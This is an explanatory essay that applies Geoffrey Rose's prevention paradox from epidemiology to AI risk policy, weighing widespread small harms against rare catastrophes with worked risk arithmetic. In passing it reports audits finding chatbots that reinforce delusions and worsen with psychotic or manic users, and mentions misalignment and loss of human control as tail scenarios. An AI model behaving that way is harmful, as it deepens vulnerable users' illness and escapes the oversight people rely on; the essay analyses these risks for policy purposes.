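# Should AI risk policy target many small harms or a few extreme scenarios?

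## What did public health disagree about?

AI risk policy consists of the laws, company practices and research funding meant to reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Some of these harms are slight for each person but very widespread, while others are unlikely but would be enormous. Public health has had a comparable argument since the 1980s, over whether to lower risk slightly for a whole population or sharply for the few people in most danger. The central figure in that argument is Geoffrey Rose, an epidemiologist at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. Rose first set out his view in a 1981 paper on heart disease in the *British Medical Journal*, then developed it in the paper *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985) and the book *The Strategy of Preventive Medicine* (1992).

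### Why this person, and why this population?

A doctor treating a patient with heart disease asks why this person fell ill, and looks for differences between the patient and healthy neighbours, such as genes, weight or smoking. Rose thought this was a good question, but it leaves out why the illness is common in one population and rare in another. The two questions can have quite different answers.

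His main example compared systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) among middle-aged Kenyan nomads and middle-aged London civil servants. The men's readings varied by about the same proportion within each group, perhaps for much the same reasons, chiefly genetic ones. But the whole range of readings was higher in London, so high blood pressure was common there and absent among the nomads. Fully explaining why one civil servant had higher pressure than another would not explain why high blood pressure was so common in London, because that depended on something that affected all the Londoners.

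A cause that reaches everybody is also very hard to detect by studying only that population. Rose pointed out that if every person smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies comparing the sick with the healthy would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because only inherited susceptibility would distinguish the two groups. He also gave a real example from Britain, where towns with softer drinking water had higher death rates from heart and circulatory disease. The pattern vanished within Scotland, where all the water is soft. Rose called the factors that distinguish sick individuals from healthy ones the causes of cases, and the factors that determine a population's rate of new illness the causes of incidence.

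### Two strategies

Each question has its own kind of prevention. In a high-risk strategy, doctors find the people at greatest risk and protect them, for instance by screening adults for high blood pressure and prescribing tablets to those who have it. In a population strategy, governments or other bodies lower risk a little for everyone by changing a shared cause. *Will Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Widen Health Inequalities?* lists Denmark's ban on industrial trans fats, Finland's halving of the salt in processed food, and smoke-free public places in Scotland, Ireland and Italy. A high-risk strategy lowers the upper end of the risk distribution (how the chance of harm varies across a population), while a population strategy shifts the whole distribution downwards.

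Rose acknowledged that the high-risk strategy had advantages. The advice fits the person who receives it, so patient and doctor both take it seriously. In one trial, his team screened about 20,000 London civil servants, identified about 1,500 smokers who had other signs of heart or lung trouble, and counselled a random half of them to stop. Rose attributed the excellent results to the men's knowledge that they had a special reason to quit. Effective counselling takes a lot of time, so it makes sense to focus it on the people who need it most. And if a treatment has the same side effects for everybody, the people with the most to gain get the best balance of benefit and harm.

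The screening this strategy requires is expensive, doctors have to repeat it, and the people who turn up are often those at least risk. It also finds many borderline cases for whom there is no suitable treatment. The strategy does not address the underlying cause, so every generation produces new susceptible people to find and protect. These people have to eat, drink or smoke differently from their friends and colleagues, which few manage for long.

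Predictions of who will fall ill are also weak. In the UK Heart Disease Prevention Project, the 2% of men at highest risk had both risk factors and early signs of heart disease. Over five years, 22% of them had a heart attack, but they accounted for only 12% of all the attacks. Rose had long been pleased with his own low coronary risk, until he realised that coronary heart disease was still by far the most common cause of death for men like him.

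Better prediction would not help much where the high-risk group is small. Rose showed this with figures for Down's syndrome, a genetic condition that is more common in babies of older mothers. Each case count below is the group's risk multiplied by its share of births. The other columns are Rose's, and small mismatches come from rounding.

| Mother's age | Risk per 1,000 births | Share of all births | Cases if there are 100,000 births in all | Share of all cases |
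|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 0.7 | 78% | 54.6 | 51% |
| 30–34 | 1.3 | 16% | 20.8 | 20% |
| 35–39 | 3.7 | 5% | 18.5 | 16% |
| 40–44 | 13.1 | 0.95% | 12.4 | 11% |
| 45 and over | 34.6 | 0.05% | 1.7 | 2% |

A mother of 45 or over had nearly fifty times the risk of a mother under 30. But women under 30 had 78,000 of every 100,000 births, and at 0.7 cases per 1,000 births, they had about 55 cases, half of the total. Women of 40 and over had 1,000 births and about 14 cases, so a programme that prevented every case in this group would still have left 87% of all cases.

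Skin cancer has a similar pattern. The World Health Organization (WHO) noted in its 2002 World Health Report that the 9% of people with three or more risk factors for melanoma had only 24% of the cases. NextGenU, an online course provider, reproduces the passage.

Both sets of figures can also support the other side. Older mothers had 1% of the births but 13% of the Down's syndrome cases, so an hour of a doctor's time would have reached far more cases among them than among younger mothers. Rose's table shows where the cases occurred, but not the resources needed to reach them.

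Rose claimed that the population strategy had large potential. He calculated from the Framingham Study, a long-running American study of heart disease, that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 mm Hg would cut the deaths attributable to blood pressure by about 30%. The strategy addresses the underlying cause of disease. It can also become self-sustaining, because once not smoking is normal, or food companies have adapted to a new diet, nobody has to keep persuading individuals.

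### The prevention paradox

The main weakness of the population strategy is what Rose called the prevention paradox, that a measure that brings much benefit to a population offers little to each person in it. Suppose a measure lowers everyone's yearly risk of dying from a disease from 4 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. In a city of a million people, it would prevent 1,000 deaths a year. But out of every 1,000 residents, 996 would not have died of the disease that year anyway, three would still die of it, and one would be saved, usually without knowing it.

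Seat belts and vaccination are both like this, and Rose thought it explained why health education so often disappoints. People act for large and immediate rewards, and a slightly better chance of being alive in ten years is neither. Many doctors who took up anti-smoking advice with enthusiasm also gave up when only 5 or 10% of their patients stopped. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*, an article that applies Rose's ideas to prevention by algorithm, uses the phrase "individualising pull" for the result. Helping identifiable people at high risk is intuitively attractive, and the population strategy has to compete with it for support.

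During the COVID-19 pandemic, the phrase "prevention paradox" gained another meaning. In an April 2020 interview quoted by the Malaysian news site CodeBlue, the German virologist Christian Drosten complained that Germans saw half-empty intensive care units and decided the lockdown had been an overreaction. He called this a "prevention paradox". *Mechanics of pandemics* explains why this reaction is likely. If a disease is severe and hospital places are few, infections must stay so rare that most people never know anyone who is ill.

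*COVID-19 – An Opportunity to Redesign Health Policy Thinking* and some other works attribute this idea to Rose, but his paradox is different. Drosten was describing people who doubt a precaution because its success has removed the evidence of danger. Rose's paradox would hold even if everyone knew exactly how well the measure worked. "Preparedness paradox" is a clearer name for the pandemic case.

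### Removing a hazard or adding a remedy

A small benefit per person can easily be cancelled by side effects. If a measure saves one person in a thousand, a side effect that kills one in a thousand cancels the benefit, and a risk that low is hard to detect. Rose therefore held measures for a whole population to different standards. He was willing to presume that removing an abnormal exposure, such as tobacco smoke or polluted air, is safe because it returns people to biologically normal conditions. When a measure leaves the cause in place and adds something protective, such as a drug, a vaccine or even jogging, he put the burden of proof on whoever proposes it.

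His cautionary example was clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug that researchers in the 1960s believed had no serious side effects. In *A co-operative trial in the primary prevention of ischaemic heart disease*, Oliver, Heady and colleagues (1978) reported on 15,745 healthy men aged 30 to 59 in Edinburgh, Budapest and Prague. They gave clofibrate to a random half of the volunteers whose cholesterol was in the top third, and olive oil in identical capsules to the other half. A further group, with low cholesterol, also took olive oil.

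After an average of 5.3 years, the treated men had 25% fewer non-fatal heart attacks than the men with high cholesterol who took olive oil. But fatal heart attacks were no less common, and deaths from all causes were more common, at 162 against 127, or 4.9 against 3.8 per 1,000 men a year. More than twice as many treated men had their gall bladders removed because of gallstones. The investigators advised against community-wide use of the drug.

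The evidence was a little less clear than Rose's summary that clofibrate "seems to have killed more than it saved". After the investigators adjusted for age, death rates did not differ significantly among the three groups, and they suspected that the comparison group had unusually few deaths by chance. *W.H.O. cooperative trial on primary prevention of ischaemic heart disease using clofibrate* (1980) strengthened the case against the drug. It reported 25% more deaths in the treated group over an average of 9.6 years, but no single disease was responsible and the investigators could not settle on an explanation. *WHO cooperative trial on primary prevention of ischaemic heart disease with clofibrate* (Oliver, Heady and colleagues, 1984) then weakened the case. After an average of 13.2 years, the excess had fallen to 11%, and the last four years had added nothing to it. Detecting a harm of this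 size took a trial of more than 15,000 men, and the trial still did not establish the cause.

The trial figures also suggest why an added remedy may suit a few high-risk people better than a large group. Among the quarter of men at highest risk, those on the drug had 3.7 fewer major heart events per 1,000 a year. In the lower-risk half, the reduction averaged about 0.9, though the numbers were small. In *Combating Disease Mongering*, Heath (2006) states the general rule that the less people need a treatment, the more of them have to take it for one to benefit, while the rate of side effects stays the same.

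Heath complained that medicine had accepted Rose's arithmetic but forgotten his warnings. Drug companies gain when the threshold for treatment falls, and under one set of European guidelines, 76% of adults in a Norwegian county counted as at increased risk. Giving tablets to most adults leaves the shared cause in place, even though it may look like a population strategy. Heath wanted governments to decide first how much preventive treatment to pay for, perhaps enough for the 10% at greatest risk, and then set the thresholds to match.

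Rose wrote that the two strategies were "not usually in competition" and expected many diseases to need both for a long time. But he thought finding and controlling the causes of incidence should always come first. He saw the high-risk strategy as a temporary measure, needed for as long as those causes were unknown or beyond control. WHO also called the approaches complementary in 2002, and described the balance between them as a key challenge. People in public health have continued to disagree about that balance and about Rose's claim about what comes first.

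### The same choice in AI policy

Rose's ideas have already spread beyond medicine. *Synergising Public Health Concepts with the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction*, a glossary that links public health to an international agreement on disasters, includes the prevention paradox among its concepts for disaster planners. The ideas apply less neatly to AI, because Rose's high-risk group consisted of people and an AI catastrophe is an event. (His "high-risk" is also unrelated to the "high-risk AI systems" of European Union law, which are a legal category.) The choice about where to put effort is still similar.

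A diffuse harm is small or rare for each person but spread over very many people. An example would be a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users that occasionally gives one of them the wrong dose of a medicine. A tail scenario is an outcome that people think improbable but extremely severe, such as mass death or the permanent loss of human control. An AI system might, for instance, help a small group to make and release a virus that kills millions. Expected harm puts both on one scale. It is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its severity, added up over all the outcomes:

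expected harm = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + …

If 100 million people use a chatbot whose mistakes give each of them a one-in-a-million chance of dying in a given year, the expected harm is 100 deaths a year. A one-in-a-million chance each year of an AI disaster that kills 100 million people has the same expected harm. These numbers are invented, but they show how risks with equal expected harm can differ. About 100 people would die from the chatbot's mistakes every year, so officials could in principle investigate the deaths, try a remedy and count again. The disaster would cause no deaths in nearly every year, so nobody could check the one-in-a-million figure by counting.

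Governments, research funders and AI companies have limited money, staff and political attention. The policy question is how much of these they should devote to making common AI harms a little rarer for everyone, how much to making extreme outcomes less likely, and whether some measures do both.

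## Who or what is the high-risk group when the risk comes from AI?

Rose's two strategies require a population whose members carry different amounts of risk. In medicine, the members are people. With AI, they could be the people who use the technology, the companies that develop it, or possible futures. The high-risk group depends on which population we choose, and the same measure can be a high-risk strategy for companies and a population strategy for their customers.

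Few authors have applied Rose's ideas to AI. The clearest case is *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*, in which Christoph Dockweiler and two colleagues at the University of Siegen discuss apps that use AI to write personal advice about alcohol, tobacco and other drugs. They describe an "algorithmic prevention paradox": the more closely an app fits its advice to each user, the less it can do about causes that affect everybody. An app might work out that a user lives near many shops selling alcohol and adjust its advice, but this would not reduce the number of shops. The article is about using AI to prevent harm from drugs, so it does not address how to divide effort on AI risk. An AI company could still make the same mistake with its own product by adding safeguards for particular users and leaving the product's default behaviour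 unchanged.

### When the population is people

If the population is everyone AI affects, the high-risk group is the people it is most likely to hurt. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), an article on chatbots and mental illness, cites two studies from OpenAI and MIT that linked heavy chatbot use to loneliness, social isolation and emotional dependence. The most isolated participants accounted for these associations. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes an audit of 810 simulated conversations of up to ten turns each. The chatbots behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and the chatbots' behaviour got worse as the conversations went on. An audit like this can show how chatbots respond to vulnerable people, but not how many real people are harmed.

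Protections for teenagers are an example of a high-risk strategy. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) announced a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026), the company now automatically moves users it judges to be under 18, and those who give their age as 13 to 17, to a version with stronger protections and more parental controls.

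Age prediction can make the same two kinds of error as a medical screening test. It can miss a 15-year-old, or it can put an adult in the version for teenagers. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards — but Safety Gaps Remain* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its automated systems make mistakes. Even a perfect age test would miss vulnerable adults, such as a 30-year-old with psychosis.

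A population strategy would change the product's default for everyone. For instance, a company could retrain its chatbot to stop agreeing with false beliefs. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes such loops as a systematic failure mode of chatbots in mental health conversations. If the fault is in the product, changing it also protects the people whom screening misses.

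Such a change can also happen much faster than most of Rose's. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single model update can alter the exposure of millions of people, wherever they live. Like Finland's cut in the salt in processed food, an update works without anyone persuading individuals.

Parikh and colleagues, who take their framework from research on air pollution rather than from Rose, distinguish between personal and ambient exposure to AI. Personal exposure comes from using AI directly, while ambient exposure comes from decisions that institutions make with AI, such as an insurer's response to a claim or a hospital's ranking of emergency patients. In a survey they cite, 57% of American adults used generative AI for at least one personal purpose, but the other 43% may still have had ambient exposure. A rule for the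 hospital or insurer can protect people from a system they do not use themselves, whereas advice to individual users cannot.

They also warn that the comparison with pollution is limited because AI can help people as well as harm them. Moderate use might be beneficial and extreme use harmful. Rose's presumption that removing a hazard is safe therefore does not apply, and a new default for an AI system needs testing, as a new drug does. For example, making a chatbot more cautious for everyone could prevent some bad medical advice but also withhold good advice from people who cannot see a doctor.

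The two strategies can be used together. *Analysis of selected digital risks* recommends both a population-based approach to digital harms and preventive programmes for children, older adults and people with little digital literacy.

### When the population is developers

A population can be made up of things other than people. Fuller and Morency (2013), in *A Population Approach to Transportation Planning*, applied Rose's ideas to road deaths and treated a city's intersections as a population. Traffic engineers usually look for "black spots", intersections with unusually many collisions, and repair them. In Montreal, only 4% of pedestrian injuries happened at the 22 intersections the city had identified as black spots, and the rest were spread across more than 3,500 other places. Fuller and Morency therefore argued for reducing traffic everywhere.

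For AI, the equivalent of a black spot is a frontier developer, one of the few companies that build the most capable models. A government using a high-risk strategy might require independent experts to test these companies' new models for dangerous abilities before release, and some laws already single out frontier developers. A population strategy would set engineering standards for every organisation that builds or uses AI, even a clinic with an automated booking system. The standards might require each organisation to record and correct failures. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* argues that such standards would let legislators target specific, observable failures without settling disputes about superintelligent AI.

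The share of the danger that comes from a few companies depends on the harm. Thousands of organisations can use an ordinary AI tool carelessly, so everyday mistakes may be as scattered as Montreal's injuries. The ability to help design a new virus is likely to appear first in the most capable models, which few companies can build. But this group may grow. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) argues that AI is moving away from "Big Compute", the assumption that powerful systems require enormous amounts of computing power. Regulators who look for the riskiest developers by finding the largest computers will miss more of those developers as dangerous abilities come to require less computing power.

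Frontier developers also differ from Rose's patients because they mostly put other people at risk, as a factory does when it pollutes a river. A man with high blood pressure has a good reason to accept treatment because he is himself at risk. A developer that delays a model for more tests may lose customers to a competitor, so a regulator cannot count on the motivation that helped Rose's London smokers to quit.

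A rule for one company can still reach a huge number of people. *Technological folie à deux* reports that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in 2025. Requiring OpenAI to change the chatbot's default would be a high-risk strategy with respect to developers, because it singles out one company, but a population strategy with respect to users, because the new default would apply to all of them.

### When the population is possible futures

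The policy question compares everyday harms with disasters, so its population is the set of possible futures. In most of these futures, perhaps, AI causes many small harms but no disaster. The few in which it does cause a disaster are the high-risk group.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides harms by severity. Individual and local harms, such as a crash by a self-driving car or a biased hiring decision, affect particular people or places. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential.

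A high-risk strategy works on one scenario at a time. For instance, companies that make DNA to order could check every order for sequences from dangerous viruses, in case a customer is following an AI system's instructions for building one. A population strategy works on conditions that affect nearly all futures. Grey and Segerie call these "risk amplifiers" because they make every kind of AI risk more likely and more severe. One is competition that pushes companies to release systems before testing them adequately. If developers agreed on a minimum testing period, they might catch faulty medical advice as well as early signs of misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend).

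Checking DNA orders would help only if the disaster involved ordered DNA. Rose's doubts about prediction apply here, since a disaster could also come from a scenario nobody had listed. Reducing competitive pressure does not require predicting how a disaster would happen, but it is harder because rival companies and governments would all have to cooperate.

### Why possible futures are unlike patients

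Rose compared people's chances of getting the same disease. His table counted every case of Down's syndrome equally, whatever the mother's age, so the groups differed in probability but not in severity, whereas possible futures differ in both. The table below sorts some medical and AI harms by what they mean for one person. The AI examples are placed only roughly, because nobody has measured most of their probabilities.

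| | Lower severity per person | Higher severity per person |
|---|---|---|
| Higher probability per person | Medicine: a cold. AI: a chatbot's wrong answer to a homework question | Medicine: a heart attack in a man with several risk factors. AI: worsening delusions in a user with psychosis who relies on a chatbot |
| Lower probability per person | Medicine: fainting after a vaccination. AI: age prediction putting an adult in the version for teenagers | Medicine: a fatal side effect of a common drug. AI: a fatal mistake about a dose, or a pandemic from a virus that someone designed with AI |

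A fatal dosing mistake and an AI-assisted pandemic are in the same cell because both would be improbable and deadly for any particular person. They differ in how many people would die together.

Patients mostly fall ill independently of one another, so the total number of cases is predictable even though individual cases are not. Suppose each of a million people has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from a disease this year. The expected number of deaths is 1,000, and the actual number will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that kills all million people gives the same expected number, but the actual number would be either zero or a million.

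AI's everyday harms fall somewhere in between. A faulty model update can affect millions of people on the same day. Parikh and colleagues add that one person's use of an AI system can change what it shows that person's friends, so researchers cannot treat users as separate cases.

Rose was wary of paying too much attention to deaths that happen all at once. In a passage that Fuller and Morency quote, he noted that road accidents kill far more people than plane crashes, but only the crashes lead to public inquiries. His complaint is fair for plane crashes, because the passengers' deaths are no worse than the same number on the roads and the rest of society carries on. But a catastrophe that killed a tenth of the world's population could also destroy the hospitals, governments and food supplies that the survivors needed. In that case, the deaths would be worse than the same number spread over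 time, because they would lead to more deaths.

Some disasters would also be irreversible. Researchers could test clofibrate in a trial and then advise against its wider use. But humanity could not learn from an existential catastrophe and build better safeguards afterwards, as Grey and Segerie point out, so its precautions would have to work the first time.

There is also no base rate for such an event, meaning a frequency observed in past cases. Researchers in Framingham could follow thousands of residents and count heart attacks, but there is no comparable record from which to count AI catastrophes. There is no real screening test either. OpenAI could check its age predictions against the known ages of a sample of users, but testing whether a model can help someone design a virus does not show how likely anyone is to do it, or how many people would die.

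Rose's patients all existed, so a doctor who treats 100 high-risk men will help some of them. But only one future will happen, and a government that prepares for 100 disasters will probably see few of them, or none. The number of scenarios also depends on how an analyst divides them. "A pandemic caused with AI" could be one scenario or 50, one for each virus. Patients are already separate people, so a doctor can count them without making this choice.

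### What this does to Rose's arithmetic

Rose's best-known lesson was that many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. This does not by itself show that AI policy should concentrate on widespread small harms, because which group produces more cases depends on how much risk varies across the population.

In medicine that distance has a limit, because nobody's risk can exceed 100%. In Rose's table, mothers aged 45 and over had 50 of every 100,000 births, or 0.05%. If all 50 of those babies had had Down's syndrome, they would still have made up only about a third of the total cases, because there were about 106 among all the other mothers.

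Severity can vary far more than that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI's everyday mistakes kill 1,000 people in every possible future, and that one future in 10,000 also has a disaster that kills 100 million. The everyday mistakes contribute 1,000 expected deaths. The disaster contributes 100 million divided by 10,000, which is 10,000 expected deaths. One future in 10,000 would therefore account for about 91% of the expected deaths.

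The result is very sensitive to the probability of disaster. If that probability is one in 10 million instead, the disaster contributes 10 expected deaths, about 1% of the total. Without a base rate, people have to use indirect evidence and judgement to choose between such figures. So Rose's arithmetic alone does not favour the tail scenarios either. It also leaves out how much of each harm a given amount of money could prevent.

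### Preventing a catastrophe protects everyone a little

The label "high-risk strategy" can be misleading for work on catastrophes. The work concentrates on a few possible futures, but it is a population measure because it protects a large group of people. Suppose a policy removes a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a disaster that would kill 100 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people. If everyone is equally exposed, each person's yearly risk of dying falls by only one in 80 million, which makes the policy an extreme case of the prevention paradox. A measure that cut a person's yearly risk by one in 1,000 would benefit that person 80,000 times as much.

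Disaster planners already think about some precautions this way. An earthquake near Christchurch, New Zealand, killed 185 people in February 2011 and damaged nearly three quarters of the region's housing. *Synergising Public Health Concepts with the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction* treats a stricter building code as a population measure, even though residents benefit from it only if a major earthquake comes. The high-risk strategy would be to make only the homes of elderly and disabled people safer, which would protect some of the people in most danger but leave most of the city's tenants in weak buildings.

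Earthquakes recur, so engineers can see which buildings stayed standing and improve the building code. An AI catastrophe might never happen even without a policy to prevent it, so if none occurs, nobody can tell whether the policy saved anyone. When officials act against a common disease, they can at least see the number of deaths fall.

Moral philosophers disagree about whether such tiny benefits to individuals can add up to a strong claim. It is hard to win support for either preventing a catastrophe or improving a chatbot's default, because nobody can point to the people who will benefit. Protections for teenagers have a political advantage because parents know whom they are for.

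## When does a small improvement for everyone prevent more than a large one for a few?

Rose's figures on Down's syndrome favoured the population strategy because women of 40 and over had only 13% of the cases. If their share had been 60%, the figures would have favoured the high-risk strategy. The answer depends first on the concentration of harm, which is the share of total harm that occurs among the people at highest risk. Under a common assumption about how risk varies, a single number determines that share.

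### From unequal risks to a share of cases

If many separate factors each multiply a person's risk (for example, one gene by 1.1 and a habit by 1.5), the risks across a population tend to follow a log-normal distribution, in which most people are below the average and a few are far above it. This is because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and a sum of many small, independent amounts tends to follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Pharoah, Antoniou and colleagues (2002), in *Polygenic susceptibility to breast cancer*, used this model to estimate how well genes could identify the women who would develop the disease.

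The share of cases follows in four steps:

1. Let r be a person's risk and y its natural logarithm. Across the population, y follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. A larger s means more unequal risks.
2. Someone with twice the risk contributes twice as many expected cases. To get the distribution of cases, we therefore multiply the number of people at each level of risk by r, which equals exp(y). The result is another bell curve of the same width, with its centre at m + s² instead of m. This is because exp(−(y − m)²/2s²) × exp(y) is proportional to exp(−(y − m − s²)²/2s²).
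3. The riskiest fraction of the population, q, consists of everyone more than z standard deviations above m. For the top tenth, z is 1.28, because 10% of any normal distribution lies beyond that point.
4. The centre of the cases is s² above m, or s standard deviations. The cut-off is therefore only z − s standard deviations above the centre of the cases, and the share of cases beyond it is:

share of cases = Φ(s − z)

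Φ(x) is the fraction of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean. Φ(0) is one half, and any spreadsheet can calculate the other values. If s is 1, the top tenth's share is Φ(1 − 1.28), or about 39%. The formula does not include the mean, m, so the share does not depend on how common the disease is.

The model suits only rare outcomes, because a log-normal distribution has no upper limit and a probability cannot exceed 100%. If s is 2 and the average risk is 1 in 10,000, practically nobody's risk reaches 100%. But if the average risk is 1 in 8, the model gives about 2% of people a risk above 100%, and those people account for nearly half of the expected cases.

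### A 10% cut for everyone or a 30% cut for the top tenth

Cutting everyone's risk by 10% prevents 10% of cases, however unequal the risks are. Cutting only the top tenth's risk by 30% prevents 30% of that group's cases, so the share of all cases prevented depends on s. The second column below compares a person one standard deviation above the middle of the bell curve with a person in the middle.

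| s | Risk compared with the middle person's | Top tenth's share of cases | Cases prevented by a 30% cut for the top tenth | Cases prevented by a 10% cut for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 22% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 39% | 12% | 10% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 76% | 23% | 10% |
| 3 | 20 times | 96% | 29% | 10% |

The population measure prevents more only in the first row, where risk is spread fairly evenly. The two measures tie when the top tenth has a third of the cases, at an s of about 0.85. In general, the population measure prevents more when the high-risk group's share of cases is smaller than the population cut divided by the targeted cut. If doctors could cut the top tenth's risk by 60% instead of 30%, the measures would tie at a share of one sixth, with an s of 0.31.

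Medical studies suggest which values of s are realistic. Pharoah and colleagues estimated that the half of women at highest risk would have 62% of breast cancers if doctors used the risk factors known at the time, but 88% if they could identify every relevant gene. The formula reproduces these figures when s is 0.3 and 1.2, respectively. *Cost-effectiveness and Benefit-to-Harm Ratio of Risk-Stratified Screening for Breast Cancer* assumed 0.66 for a combination of some genes and other risk factors. For ovarian cancer, *A risk prediction algorithm for ovarian cancer incorporating BRCA1, BRCA2, common alleles* estimated 1.43.

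Walsh, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *How many future dementia cases would be missed by a high‐risk screening program?*, tested five ways of predicting dementia on about 30,000 people in Norfolk, England, using up to 29 years of health records. Even with the best method, the fifth of people with the highest predicted risk had only 32% of the cases. Alcohol-related injuries were much more concentrated. Rossow, Bogstrand and colleagues (2013), in *Associations between heavy episodic drinking and alcohol related injuries*, compared patients at an Oslo hospital with a sample of the Norwegian public. The 6.6% of drinkers who got drunk at least several times a month had 42% of the injuries.

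We can use COVID-19 deaths to check the shape of the distribution as well as its width. *Uncovering Clinical Risk Factors and Predicting Severe COVID-19 Cases Using UK Biobank Data* reports that the 5%, 10% and 20% of people with the highest predicted risk accounted for 32.5%, 45.7% and 63.5% of the deaths. With s = 1.18, the formula gives 32%, 46% and 63%.

The next table shows the formula's results for all of these values. The dementia figures are approximate because 12.5% of the people in Norfolk developed the disease.

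| Outcome | s | Top tenth's share of cases | Cases prevented by a 30% cut for the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, risk factors known in 2002 | 0.3 | 16% | 5% |
| Dementia | 0.37 | 18% | 5% |
| Breast cancer, some genes and other factors | 0.66 | 27% | 8% |
| COVID-19 deaths | 1.18 | 46% | 14% |
| Breast cancer, every relevant gene | 1.2 | 47% | 14% |
| Alcohol-related injuries | 1.3 | 51% | 15% |
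| Ovarian cancer | 1.43 | 56% | 17% |

A 10% cut for everyone would prevent more cases in the first three rows and fewer in the other four. None of these values is close to 3.

Rossow and colleagues took their result as support for the prevention paradox, since most of the injuries happened to drinkers outside the high-risk group. But a 30% cut in the heaviest drinkers' risk would prevent 12.5% of the injuries, more than a 10% cut for all drinkers would. Showing that most cases lie outside the high-risk group, as Rose did with Down's syndrome, is therefore not enough, because the comparison also depends on the size of each cut. *Distribution of Major Health Risks* suggests that targeting young men who binge drink might prevent road injuries more effectively than a higher alcohol tax. By contrast, most of the harm from blood pressure occurs among people whose readings are only moderately raised,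 so much of it remains when only severe cases are treated.

Breast cancer appears three times in the table with very different values of s. Women's true risks may be very unequal, but doctors can act only on the differences they can detect, so for a high-risk strategy, s has to describe predicted risk. If doctors could detect half of the genetic variation in risk, measured as s², s would fall from 1.2 to 0.85, where the two measures tie. A population strategy avoids this problem because nobody has to predict who will fall ill.

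### Side effects and the treatment threshold

So far the measures have had no side effects. Glasziou and a colleague (1995), in *An evidence based approach to individualising treatment*, give a simple way to include them. Suppose a treatment cuts a person's risk, r, by a fraction e, and does an amount of harm, h, to each person treated. The expected benefit is r × e, so:

net benefit = (r × e) − h

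This is positive when r is greater than h/e. The best policy is therefore to treat everyone whose risk exceeds h/e and nobody else. Leaving out a person above that threshold would lose some benefit, and adding a person below it would do more harm than good.

The population and high-risk strategies are different settings of this rule. In the invented example below, the average risk of a disease is 1,000 per 100,000 people a year, s is 1, and a treatment cuts risk by 30% but has side effects as serious as the disease. The last three columns show the cases prevented minus the side effects caused, per 100,000 people in the population.

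| Side effects per 100,000 people treated (h) | Risk per 100,000 above which to treat (h/e) | Share of population above it | Net benefit of following the rule | Net benefit of treating everyone | Net benefit of treating only the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 300 | 300 | 117 |
| 50 | 167 | 90% | 252 | 250 | 112 |
| 200 | 667 | 46% | 153 | 100 | 97 |
| 600 | 2,000 | 12% | 57 | −300 | 57 |

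A completely safe treatment should go to everybody, while a dangerous one should go only to about the tenth of people at highest risk. With 200 side effects per 100,000, the best policy is to treat slightly less than half the population, which matches neither of Rose's strategies. Rose's two standards of proof also fit the rule. He presumed that removing an abnormal exposure does almost no harm, which puts the threshold near zero. For an added remedy such as clofibrate, the harm (h) may be large enough to matter but too small for a trial to measure well, so nobody knows exactly where the threshold is.

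When the side effect and the disease differ in severity, applying the rule requires an estimate of how many cases of the disease are as bad as one case of the side effect. Glasziou's example is warfarin, a drug that prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat but can cause fatal bleeding in the brain. In trials it cut the risk of stroke by about 73%. Quality-of-life studies suggested that one death was about as bad as four strokes. By that estimate, benefit and harm balanced for a patient with a stroke risk of 2–3% a year. In one of the trials, about 26% of the patients had none of the main risk factors and probably gained nothing on balance, even though the trial's overall result was strongly positive.

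The rule assumes that e and h are the same for everyone, which is not always true. A meta-analysis that Glasziou cites covered 13 trials of drugs for irregular heart rhythms after a heart attack. Low-risk patients who took the drugs were more likely to die than those who didn't, while patients with a yearly risk of death above 15% were less likely to die if they took them. The drugs could both prevent and cause deadly rhythms, and researchers would need very large trials with a wide range of patients to separate the two effects in the death counts.

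Tamoxifen, a drug that prevents breast cancer, shows how much a high threshold can limit what doctors achieve. *Using Risk Models for Breast Cancer Prevention* (Gail, 2013) considered American women aged 50 to 59 who still had a uterus. Tamoxifen cuts their risk of breast cancer by 49% and also prevents some hip fractures, but it causes strokes, blood clots in the lungs and cancers of the womb lining. Together, these other effects cause a net harm of about 365 life-threatening events a year per 100,000 women. The benefits therefore outweigh the harms only for women whose yearly risk of breast cancer is above 744 per 100,000 (365 divided by 0.49), which is three times the group's average. Only about 1% of the women are above that threshold.

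Without tamoxifen, 100,000 such women would have about 590 life-threatening events a year. If all of them took it, they would have 834. If doctors used a standard risk calculator and treated only the women above the threshold, the number would be 588. If doctors could predict perfectly who would get breast cancer, they would need to treat only 247 women, and the number would fall to 470. Perfect prediction would therefore prevent about 120 events a year, compared with about two using the calculator.

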